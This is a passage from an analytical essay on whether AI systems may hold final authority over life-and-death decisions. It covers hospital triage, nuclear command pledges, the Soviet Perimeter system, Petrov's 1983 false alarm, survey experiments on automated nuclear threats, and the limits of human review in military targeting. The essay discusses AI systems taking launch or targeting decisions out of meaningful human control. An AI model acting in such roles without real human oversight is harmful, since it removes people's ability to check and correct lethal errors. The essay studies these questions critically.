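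Sparrow's fallback argument is that the choice of weapon can itself express contempt. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it is disrespectful. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Similarly, if most people believe that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person as vermin, then by the customs of the time it does. Sparrow cites a public opinion survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. A campaigner writing in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also says that almost everyone who considered the idea found it abhorrent, and that this repugnance could be the "engine" of a movement against such weapons.

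An argument based on custom fails if the custom changes. People who ride in driverless cars every week may come to find lethal machines less shocking, and Sparrow admits the case is "(much) weaker" than critics of these weapons might like. He still thinks it can support a treaty, since chemical weapons also became unacceptable only after a period of argument. That seems a fair description of how such bans come about, but it means a ban would help create the moral consensus it depends on.

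If people are owed respect, perhaps they can waive it. Defenders of drones have claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two ways of being attacked are not freely consenting to either. That is convincing in war, but it does not apply to a hospital patient who would rather have a machine allocate the beds, because the hospital is not threatening the patient.

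Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), extends the dignity argument to hospitals and courts. She starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as people. She thinks a judge who sends someone to prison for life, or an official who refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, should understand what the decision means for that particular life and accept the decision as their own, which she calls bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system could agree with human experts in every case and still be unable to do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.

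She also objects that a statistical prediction is about people like the patient, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That goes too far, because Dr Amin's own estimate that Mr Costa has a 90% chance with the bed also comes from earlier patients. A better argument is that a doctor who looks closely at Mr Costa may notice a reason why he differs from those patients.

A more serious objection is that a doctor can give patients and families recognition even when a system makes the allocation. Suppose a system assigns the bed to Mr Costa, and Dr Amin then sits with Mrs Lund's family, explains the decision and answers their questions. The family may receive more attention than if she had spent the hour choosing. Susienka would say that Dr Amin is only reporting a decision she did not make. Some families would surely care about that, but others would care more about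 having the doctor's time. The difference probably could not justify a hard prohibition if the system also kept more patients alive, because some of the people whose dignity the rule protects would die when the system could have saved them.

Susienka argues more narrowly for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones. She treats urgent decisions separately from her main cases because people on the spot often cannot take back control effectively. Her argument therefore applies when Dr Amin has an hour to decide, but much less clearly when she has thirty seconds.

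### Moral repair

No apology can bring back the dead, but after a wrongful death people expect somebody to admit fault, accept punishment and make what amends they can. Usman Zafar bases a limit on this expectation in a paper on the research repository Zenodo. His "Core Ethical Boundary" would deny AI systems final authority over decisions that can cause irreversible harm. His examples are death, permanent disability, indefinite loss of liberty and ecological damage from which there is no recovery. The argument can take this form:

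1. When nobody can undo a harm, moral repair is the main remedy left.
2. Whoever makes a decision that risks such harm must therefore be able to bear responsibility, face sanctions and take part in the repair.
3. AI systems cannot do these things.
4. So an AI system must not have the final say.

Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that gave people reason to sympathise, and to feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life. Sparrow believes that machines will never get that far, though he does not claim to prove it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Engineers can retrain a model after a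 disaster, but that is closer to repairing it than to holding it responsible.

It is less clear that whoever makes a decision must also make amends for it. Institutions regularly apologise for people who can no longer do so. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo made what Winfield and colleagues describe as the first papal apology for the Holy See's role in legitimising slavery, centuries after the deaths of the popes who gave European rulers authority to enslave "infidels". If Leo can apologise for them, a hospital director can presumably apologise for a bed-allocation system, compensate the family and replace the software.

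A defender of Zafar could reply that the old popes were at least capable of remorse, and that Leo, by apologising, admits that people in his office chose wrongly. On this view, a director who apologises for a system nobody understood admits only to buying the wrong product. This reply has some merit, but buying a dangerous product and putting it in charge of dying patients could itself be a grave wrong, and a director can make amends for it.

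The argument is also weakest for the most harmful decisions. After a nuclear war, there might be no court to try the president who started it and few survivors to hear an apology. If a person should be in charge so that someone can make amends afterwards, that reason loses much of its force when amends are impossible, so the agreement among nuclear powers on human control needs some other justification.

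Zafar's proposal would constrain human decision-makers as well as machines. He argues that unstructured human judgement is inconsistent and hard to audit, and that experience becomes a poor guide when organisations change quickly. Constraining people too at least addresses the complaint that a human veto protects bad judgement.

### Decisions that belong to an office

A stranger who seized the presidency and governed brilliantly would still have no right to govern. The argument from legitimacy applies the same thought to machines:

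1. Some decisions, such as going to war, bind a whole people, including those who oppose them.
2. In a democracy, only someone whom the public has authorised and can remove may make such a decision.
3. The public cannot authorise or remove an AI system in this way.
4. So no AI system may settle such a decision, even if it would choose well.

A good objection to the claim that the public cannot authorise or remove an AI system is that an elected parliament could do both on its behalf. Voters do not elect generals or central bankers, but parliament gives these officials their powers and can take them back. It could likewise pass a law authorising an AI system for two years and requiring another vote to renew it. Voters who disliked the results could remove the government responsible.

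Part of the reply is that a public has other ways to control its officials besides removing them. Members of parliament can ask a central banker for her reasons, argue with them and sometimes change her mind. In a 1972 passage about computers that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it. Today's systems can produce reasons on request, but an official who gives reasons to parliament can also lose her job over them.

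Private ownership makes the problem worse. A government that bought a system from one of a few companies would also be buying values chosen by the company's staff, whom voters cannot remove. Leo similarly argues in *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a line that Winfield and colleagues quote, that giving AI better morals will not be enough if only "a few" people decide them.

Still, a parliament could write the values into law. If it told a system to distribute vaccines by age and then by medical risk, the system would be applying a rule that elected people had chosen and could change. A parliament could not do this for war and peace, because it cannot list in advance the circumstances in which it would want to fight. It would have to authorise the system's judgement in general, and no voter could know what decisions that would lead to. The legitimacy argument is therefore a strong objection to giving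 a system open-ended authority over strategic decisions, but a weak objection to having it apply a public rule automatically.

Even there, Susienka sees a cost. She draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. One of her examples is the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required people to return those who had escaped from slavery. Some refused, but a system that applied the Act without error would have sent everyone back. People who apply a law to a particular person have a chance to notice that the law is wrong, and a state that automated its courts would lose some of those chances. Automation would also prevent some unjust refusals, such as those of juries that would not convict lynchers.

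Dr Amin holds no elected office, so this argument applies to her only indirectly, through whoever sets the hospital's policy. Churches have their own rules about who may decide for their members, and those rules rarely involve an election.

### Arguments that also count against advice

Zafar's boundary and the argument from legitimacy concern only final authority. A president who follows an AI recommendation still holds the office, and voters can still remove her. A doctor who follows one can still apologise and face a disciplinary hearing. Neither argument gives them much reason to rely less on AI advice, as long as they could really have refused it.

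A responsibility gap can exist even when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer converts radar data into icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but has only seconds to do so and relies on an icon. If the icon was wrong, blaming the pilot may be as unfair as blaming a commander for a weapon's choice of target. Blame would be fairer if the pilot had time to check another sensor and didn't bother. Responsibility depends on whether the person could have found out that the advice was wrong, so this is an argument against relying on advice that nobody has the means to check.

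Susienka's version of the dignity argument is even more demanding. A judge might have time to check a recommendation, find it sound and pass it on without considering what it means for the defendant. Susienka thinks the defendant has then not received a human decision, even though a human signed it. She objects to institutions that give doctors and judges strong incentives to rely on AI, and points to COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers did not intend it as a stand-alone tool, she writes, but it has often become one. Her argument still allows judges to read the score if they also think about the defendant and reach a conclusion they are willing to defend as their own.

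The arguments can conflict when a hospital or an army adds a person mainly to satisfy a rule. Susienka quotes a warning by the legal scholar Karen Yeung that such people can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. If Dr Amin has thirty seconds and presses "yes", the hospital can put her name on the form, but if the recommendation was wrong, she may take the blame for a decision she had no real chance to make.

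## Strategic decisions: the case of nuclear weapons

The argument from legitimacy strongly supports human control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised such control, but their promises are not all the same, and they differ mostly on what AI may do before a leader decides. The Arms Control Association lists no such promise by the other two, Israel and North Korea.

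### What the pledges cover

The broadest wording is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the officers who pass on an order and the crews who launch the missiles. "Informing" extends the promise to the analysts who judge whether a signal on a screen is a missile. But the governments can decide for themselves which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean an operator who only watches.

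The paper does not mention AI, as the retired US general John Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He adds that the US State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI, but did not mention nuclear weapons in the published version.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The statement covers only the final decision. Software could detect an attack, classify it as real and plan the response without breaching the statement, provided that a person then gave the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* reports that it is unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with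 the statement.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US defence act for 2025, welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It also declares that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress kept the 2022 paper's idea of "executing" decisions but not "informing" them. The campaign group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop the section, which it describes as allowing AI in early warning. Because "should not" expresses a policy and the section sets no penalty, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) overstates the section's force by counting it among the laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

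In May 2026 the Trump administration restored the word "informing" in its report to the treaty conference, which promised a human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The report dropped the word "critical", so its promise, read literally, is wider than the one from 2022. But a single analyst somewhere between the satellite and the president might satisfy it.

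Russia made its first statement of this kind in its report to the same conference, according to *Messages from Moscow* (2026). The report says that Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and that its president makes the decision to use them. Russia has not defined "decisive", although in 2024 it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define that term.

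India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that humans would take "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association quotes India as promising human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which would cover much more, but India's published text has the narrower wording. India also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions", but did not answer them.

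| Pledge | The decision itself | Carrying out the order | Warnings and options beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Human | Human | Human involvement in "critical" actions |
| US and China, 2024 | Human | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638 | Human | Human | AI welcome in early warning and planning |
| US, 2026 | Human | Human | A human "in the loop", with no defined role |
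| Russia, 2026 | The president | "Decisive" human involvement, undefined | "Decisive" human involvement, undefined |
| India, 2026 | Human | Not covered | Not covered |

Other countries have tried to close the gap in the last column. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons. In the committee vote on the draft, 118 states supported it, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

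Those votes show that governments that readily promise human control of the final order would not accept a demand for it at every earlier step. They do not prove that anyone plans to automate the system. The US delegation had complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* considers the US vote on the nuclear text consistent with that outlook.

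### From sensor to order

The earlier steps matter because a president learns of an attack only through them. Planners draw up war plans and target lists long before a crisis, with time to check them. Everything else has to happen between the warning and the missiles' arrival. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says that hypersonic gliders cut it to under ten. These weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. A country whose satellites can detect the heat of the launch may lose less time, although radar confirmation would still come late.

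AI Frontiers does not divide the window between the steps, so the times below for the first three steps are invented to show how much time might be left for the leader.

| Step | 30-minute window | 15-minute window | 8-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the sensors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judging whether it is an attack | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching the leader and presenting options | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Left for the leader's decision | 20 | 5 | None |
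| Left if software checks and judges in 1 minute | 26 | 11 | 4 |

In the shortest window, the leader gets four minutes to think only if a machine speeds up the earlier steps. This is a good argument for AI in early warning, and people who care about human control should take it seriously. But the leader would then spend those minutes considering a conclusion that no person had checked.

AI can help remove false alarms at the sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so such tools could prevent a disaster. They could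 also dismiss a real missile, and the president would then never see the warning. For a country whose submarines could retaliate even after a surprise attack, missing a real missile for a few minutes is probably less dangerous than believing a false alarm. Such a country might sensibly let software cast doubt on a warning but not confirm one.

Judging whether the signals amount to an attack is harder. In November 1979 somebody accidentally loaded a training tape into a working US nuclear command computer, which then reported an attack. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the tape as a real attack. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor readings that a real attack would produce, so more careful analysis of those readings would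 not have exposed the error, and somebody had to check other information.

Designers might be able to give software some of that outside information, such as a log of every tape in use or news of whether the two countries were in a crisis. But they would have to think of each source of error in advance, and Lin calls the loading of this tape inexplicable.

The leader then needs options, and Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would react to each one. In his illustration, a model predicts China's response if US forces destroyed a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation,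 a conservative US think tank, would keep the decision with people and treat the model as one input among several. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can.

Nobody has fought a nuclear war against China, so nobody can check whether the system is right to put the chance of strikes on Guam at 10% rather than 40%. A general who says "they probably won't go nuclear" may have no better evidence, but the vague wording at least lets the president see how little anyone knows, while "10%" looks like a measurement. The system can also narrow the decision before the president sees it, for example by ranking five strikes by their risk of escalation and leaving out the option of waiting an hour.

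If the leader orders a strike, the order goes down a human chain of command. Lin says no known system lets a leader ignite missile engines by pressing a button. Every pledge that mentions "executing" or "execution" applies at this step, which is also where AI would have the least to add.

AI could also affect nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system. An intelligence summary might be based on a chatbot's reading of intercepted messages, and Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know it. He wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. That would be a daunting task because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

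Lin describes the extreme case, a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. This would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no information except what the system supplied and would probably be inclined to defer to it. By the definitions used for Dr Amin's hospital, this is decision support, but it gives the leader no more meaningful control than Dr Amin has with thirty seconds and an easy "yes" button.

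### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly suspected a fault. The number of missiles was suspiciously low, and the early-warning radars had not picked them up, as Michael Depp and Paul Scharre explained in War on the Rocks in 2024.

Accounts differ on what he did next. Depp and Scharre say he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, say he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. In both versions, he kept a false alarm from being reported to the Soviet leadership as an attack by asking whether the data made sense, since a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only a few missiles.

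The case is good evidence that a machine can report a false warning with high confidence and that a person can notice the error. It also shows the importance of the person who judges whether a warning is real. That was Petrov's job, and he had no authority to launch anything. A promise of human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons would therefore not have protected his role. The 2022 paper arguably would have, because it also covers "informing" that decision.

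Petrov's story is a single case that became famous because it ended well, so it does not show that humans should always check such warnings, though people sometimes take it as proof. Another officer might have trusted the computer, and Petrov himself might have believed a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have launched if he had reported an attack.

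Engineers could also write Petrov's reasons into a program. It would treat any warning of a few missiles without radar confirmation as doubtful, and it would apply that rule just as well at the end of a night shift. Michael Santoro makes this argument about the soldiers and the white van, and it has some force here. But an engineer can write the rule today because Petrov thought of it in 1983. The same rule would have accepted the 1979 false alarm as real, since a realistic training tape can include many missiles and matching radar data. An officer who can ask an unplanned question is most useful when the error is new, and false alarms tend to be new because engineers fix the old ones.

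So the history supports having both the rule and the officer, and giving the officer enough time to be suspicious. A faster system might take that time away.

### Machines that guarantee retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, because a surprise attack might kill its leaders before they could order a reply, and an enemy who believed this might be tempted to attack. The system automated part of Soviet nuclear command. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

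Despite Perimeter's nickname, a living person made the final choice. The system automated the fail-safe default, which is what happens when the leader does not answer. Under a simple rule of human approval, nothing happens in that case, just as Dr Amin's bed stays empty. Perimeter instead passed the decision to somebody else if the leadership was silent and there had been a nuclear explosion. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system may still be active in some form.

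A system like this could even make a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who fear that an attack will destroy any chance of retaliation have a strong motive to fire on the first warning, before anyone can be sure it is real. If they know that retaliation will follow in any case, they can wait. A nuclear explosion is also much harder to mistake than a blip on a radar screen. But an accident could produce both signals together. If a warhead exploded by mistake near a command centre and cut its communications, the official in the bunker would have nobody to consult and would receive authority to start a war over an accident.

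In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the US command system before a president could act. A machine that guaranteed retaliation would remove that hope. Opponents of automation cannot simply dismiss the possibility that such a machine would deter an attack that would otherwise happen, in which case a rule against it would lead to millions of deaths.

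But the United States already has missile submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find, and most strategists expect them to survive a first strike. The weak point is getting an order to them. Better communications and more officials who can legally give the order would help, and neither requires a machine to decide. The proposal would look stronger if submarines became easy to find, and both Lin and Shanahan worry that AI combined with better sensors might make that happen.

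### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Perimeter was a defensive system, but they worry that a state could use a similar system to get away with aggression. Threatening a nuclear-armed country is difficult because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, and both sides know it. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does much the same, because the computer will not hold back from a suicidal launch unless its programmers tell it to.

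Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he has announced that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO carried out such strikes, and said whether they would support the strikes.

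In the first study, 800 members of the public each read one version, assigned at random. The automated version stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. A real system might have an override, so the second study dropped that sentence for a new sample of about 1,060 people, which made an effect harder to find. The third study had only 117 participants, all Members of Parliament, so each read both versions in random order.

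| Sample | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use under the automated threat | Support for defying the automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 percentage points lower |

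In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. The automated-threat group also rated the risk of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher. That perceived risk might discourage a leader from using such a system, but it might also attract one, because fear of an accident gives the other side another reason to back down.

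Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the MPs, who would be closer to the decision. Oddly, automation still made the MPs less willing to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and 117 people is a small sample.

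*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint of the research, reports that MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3% when Putin's threat was ambiguous and at about 39% when it was explicit, whether or not he automated it. A leader who wanted British politicians to believe his threat would therefore gain more from making it explicit than from automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the MPs' answers suggest only limited incentives to automate.

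The scenario also removes a difficulty that a real leader would face, which is convincing others that the system is on. Participants knew it was on because two intelligence services had confirmed it. Lin argues that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, so he thinks treaties limiting military AI are impossible to verify. For the same reason, a state would find it hard to prove that it had automated its nuclear launch. It could stage a demonstration, and Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim may frighten people. But then a leader could get part of the benefit, without the risk of accident, by claiming to have a system that was never built.

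The experiments still give reason to doubt that a promise of human control will hold by itself. A state that wants to change a border by force could gain by publicly breaking the promise during the crisis, when the gain would matter most. In ordinary technological competition, by contrast, a state usually gains by keeping its automation secret.

### Would a leader give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to AI because they are confident in their own judgement, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate important decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have little use for AI there, because nuclear weapons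 are for large targets that planners mostly choose in advance, while AI helps most with finding small, moving targets.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe a similar situation at the Pentagon, where they say nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command systems from hackers. Scharre and Depp call the 2024 US–China statement a valuable first step.

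This argument is more persuasive about ordinary times than about a leader who expects to lose a war, or to die in the first minutes of one. Soviet leaders guarded their power as jealously as anyone but still built Perimeter, although they left the launch to an officer. AI Frontiers also says that no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, which may well be true. But a president who has seen only the machine's account of an attack will base her judgement on it without feeling that she is deferring to the machine.

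AI Frontiers argues that the greater danger is AI's effect on human decisions. Governments that believe the leader in AI will win everything feel less secure as they race faster. Faked images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Leaders under time pressure also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. If they had had only eight minutes to decide, they might have chosen one of them. On this view, AI models' behaviour in simulated nuclear crises is a distraction, because no government would put a model in that position.

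The two worries are compatible, and a ban on machine launches does little about either faked images or short deadlines. The ban is still worth having, because states give up almost nothing if their leaders would never delegate the launch anyway, and allies and officials can cite a clear rule if a leader is tempted to do so. If Lin is right that nobody can verify such a ban from outside, however, each state has to restrain itself in the less visible uses.

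For those uses, Lin lists conditions that make AI less risky, including small consequences for mistakes, time for people to review the output, a clear right answer to check it against, and a wider system that keeps working if the AI fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on all of these. A filter for false missile tracks does reasonably well because engineers can test it on real launches, but operators would have little time to review its output in a crisis. A model that predicts Xi's reaction to a nuclear strike has no clear right answer to check against, and Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent or recommending courses of action.

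Lin also points out that the deadline depends partly on the weapons a country chooses to keep. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a government that relies on them is under pressure to launch before they are hit. A country without them could wait until the first explosion proved that the attack was real, but its arsenal would be smaller and an enemy would have fewer targets to destroy. Lin does not say whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles.

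In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. This promise gets far less attention than the one on human control, but it may matter more to a president who has four minutes to decide, because without time to question the warning she can do little except accept it or risk assuming it is false.

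## Choosing whom to kill: when human approval is a human decision

A president might face the decision to use nuclear weapons once, but an air campaign requires thousands of decisions to kill, and officers far below the president make most of them. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the American war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces there, promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools were reducing work that used to take hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The two statements are compatible if only the preparation takes seconds, but if the approval does too, an officer may make the final decision without any real chance to decide otherwise. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*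 (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised this concern with Congress in September.

Such an officer lacks meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where nearly everyone wants such control but few say exactly what it is. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reports that states planned to take up the debate again in Geneva in November 2026.

### Tracking and tracing

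The most detailed answer comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. The paper starts from a theory of when people control their own actions. On that theory, the process that leads to an action must be able to respond to good reasons against the action, and it must be the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second. The paper treats a weapon and its operators as one such process and adapts the two requirements to it.

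The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can check this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander does not want to hit a building with children inside. She has control only if her method would report children when they are there, would not report them when they are absent, and would change the attack accordingly.

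A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. The philosophers describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, seemingly without error. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. If the programmers know the system's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, nobody meets the condition.

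On this account, human control doesn't require a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens, although some critics of autonomous weapons demand such approval. A commander who understands a weapon well, and sends it only where it will behave as she intends, could control it without seeing every target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. An attack under human control can also still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is guilty because she is in control of it.

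The two conditions are hard to turn into a rule because they don't specify how responsive a system must be or whose reasons count. The philosophers accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

### Four questions about an approval

The conditions suggest four practical tests for an officer who approves targets. One is whether she has enough time to look at the evidence and change her mind. Another is whether she has independent information, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who did not use the system. If she has only the system's own summary, extra time only lets her read it again.

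She must have the power to refuse, which means that saying no does not damage her career or land her with an hour of extra work. A record of refusals would help outsiders judge this. If an office approves 1,000 targets out of 1,000, either the software is perfect or the office is not really deciding. But frequent refusals do not prove good judgement. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct output before they fired, because the ship's combat system had identified the airliner as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*

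Finally, she must know how often the system is wrong in the conditions she faces. Maven, the main US military AI system for finding targets, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was right less than 30% of the time. An officer who knew only the 60% figure would trust it far too much in those conditions. The figures predate the war with Iran, and the software may have improved a good deal since.

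Time, independent information and the power to refuse help with tracking, because without them new facts cannot change the outcome. Tracing includes knowing the error rates, and the officer's superiors need to know them at least as much as she does.

### Twelve minutes or seventy-two seconds

Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. If a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a ten-hour shift without a break, together they have 12,000 minutes a day.

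| Proposed targets per day | Time for each target | Reviewers needed to give each target 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 20 |
| 3,000 | 4 minutes | 60 |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds | 200 |

A reviewer who has twelve minutes for a target can compare two satellite images and read a short report, while one who has 72 seconds can check that the coordinates match the description. If the headquarters wants two people to look at each target independently, the time per reviewer falls to six minutes in the first case and 36 seconds in the second.

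When a longer target list leaves less time to review each target, the number of wrong targets approved can grow faster than the list. Suppose one proposed target in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones when they have 12 minutes for each proposal but only 20% when they have 72 seconds. With 1,000 proposals at 12 minutes each, 20 wrong targets get through. With 10,000 at 72 seconds each, 800 do, which is forty times as many from a list ten times as long. The catch rates are invented, but any fall in the catch rate as the list grows would make errors grow faster than the list.

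A sensible headquarters would spend more time on the harder targets. If reviewers gave 9,000 easy targets 30 seconds each, they would have seven and a half minutes for each of the remaining 1,000. This works only if someone can tell which targets are easy. A missile launcher in open desert probably is. But the most dangerous mistakes may involve targets that only look easy, such as a building that has been on the list for years.

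### What happens to the time that software saves

The armed forces reasonably reply that faster analysis can leave more time for judgement. Analysts used to spend much of their day finding and assembling information. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes analysts who watched drone video for sixteen hours a day and others who moved between eight disconnected screens, and nobody judges well after such work.

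Suppose a reviewer has twelve minutes for each of 1,000 targets and spends ten gathering information and two thinking about it. Software then cuts the gathering to one minute. If the list stays at 1,000 targets, she has eleven minutes to think about each one. If the list grows to 10,000 and her total time stays the same, she has 72 seconds per target, and gathering takes 60 of them, leaving 12 to think. The same software could therefore multiply her thinking time per target by more than five or cut it by nine-tenths, depending on how many targets her commanders decide to propose.

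They also choose how many people to employ. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps with Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They expect similar tools to speed up other military planning "while maintaining quality and human judgement". That may be possible, but if 20 people produce what 2,000 did, each is responsible for a hundred times as many targets. Keeping 200 of the 2,000 would give each target ten times as much human attention as 20 people can.

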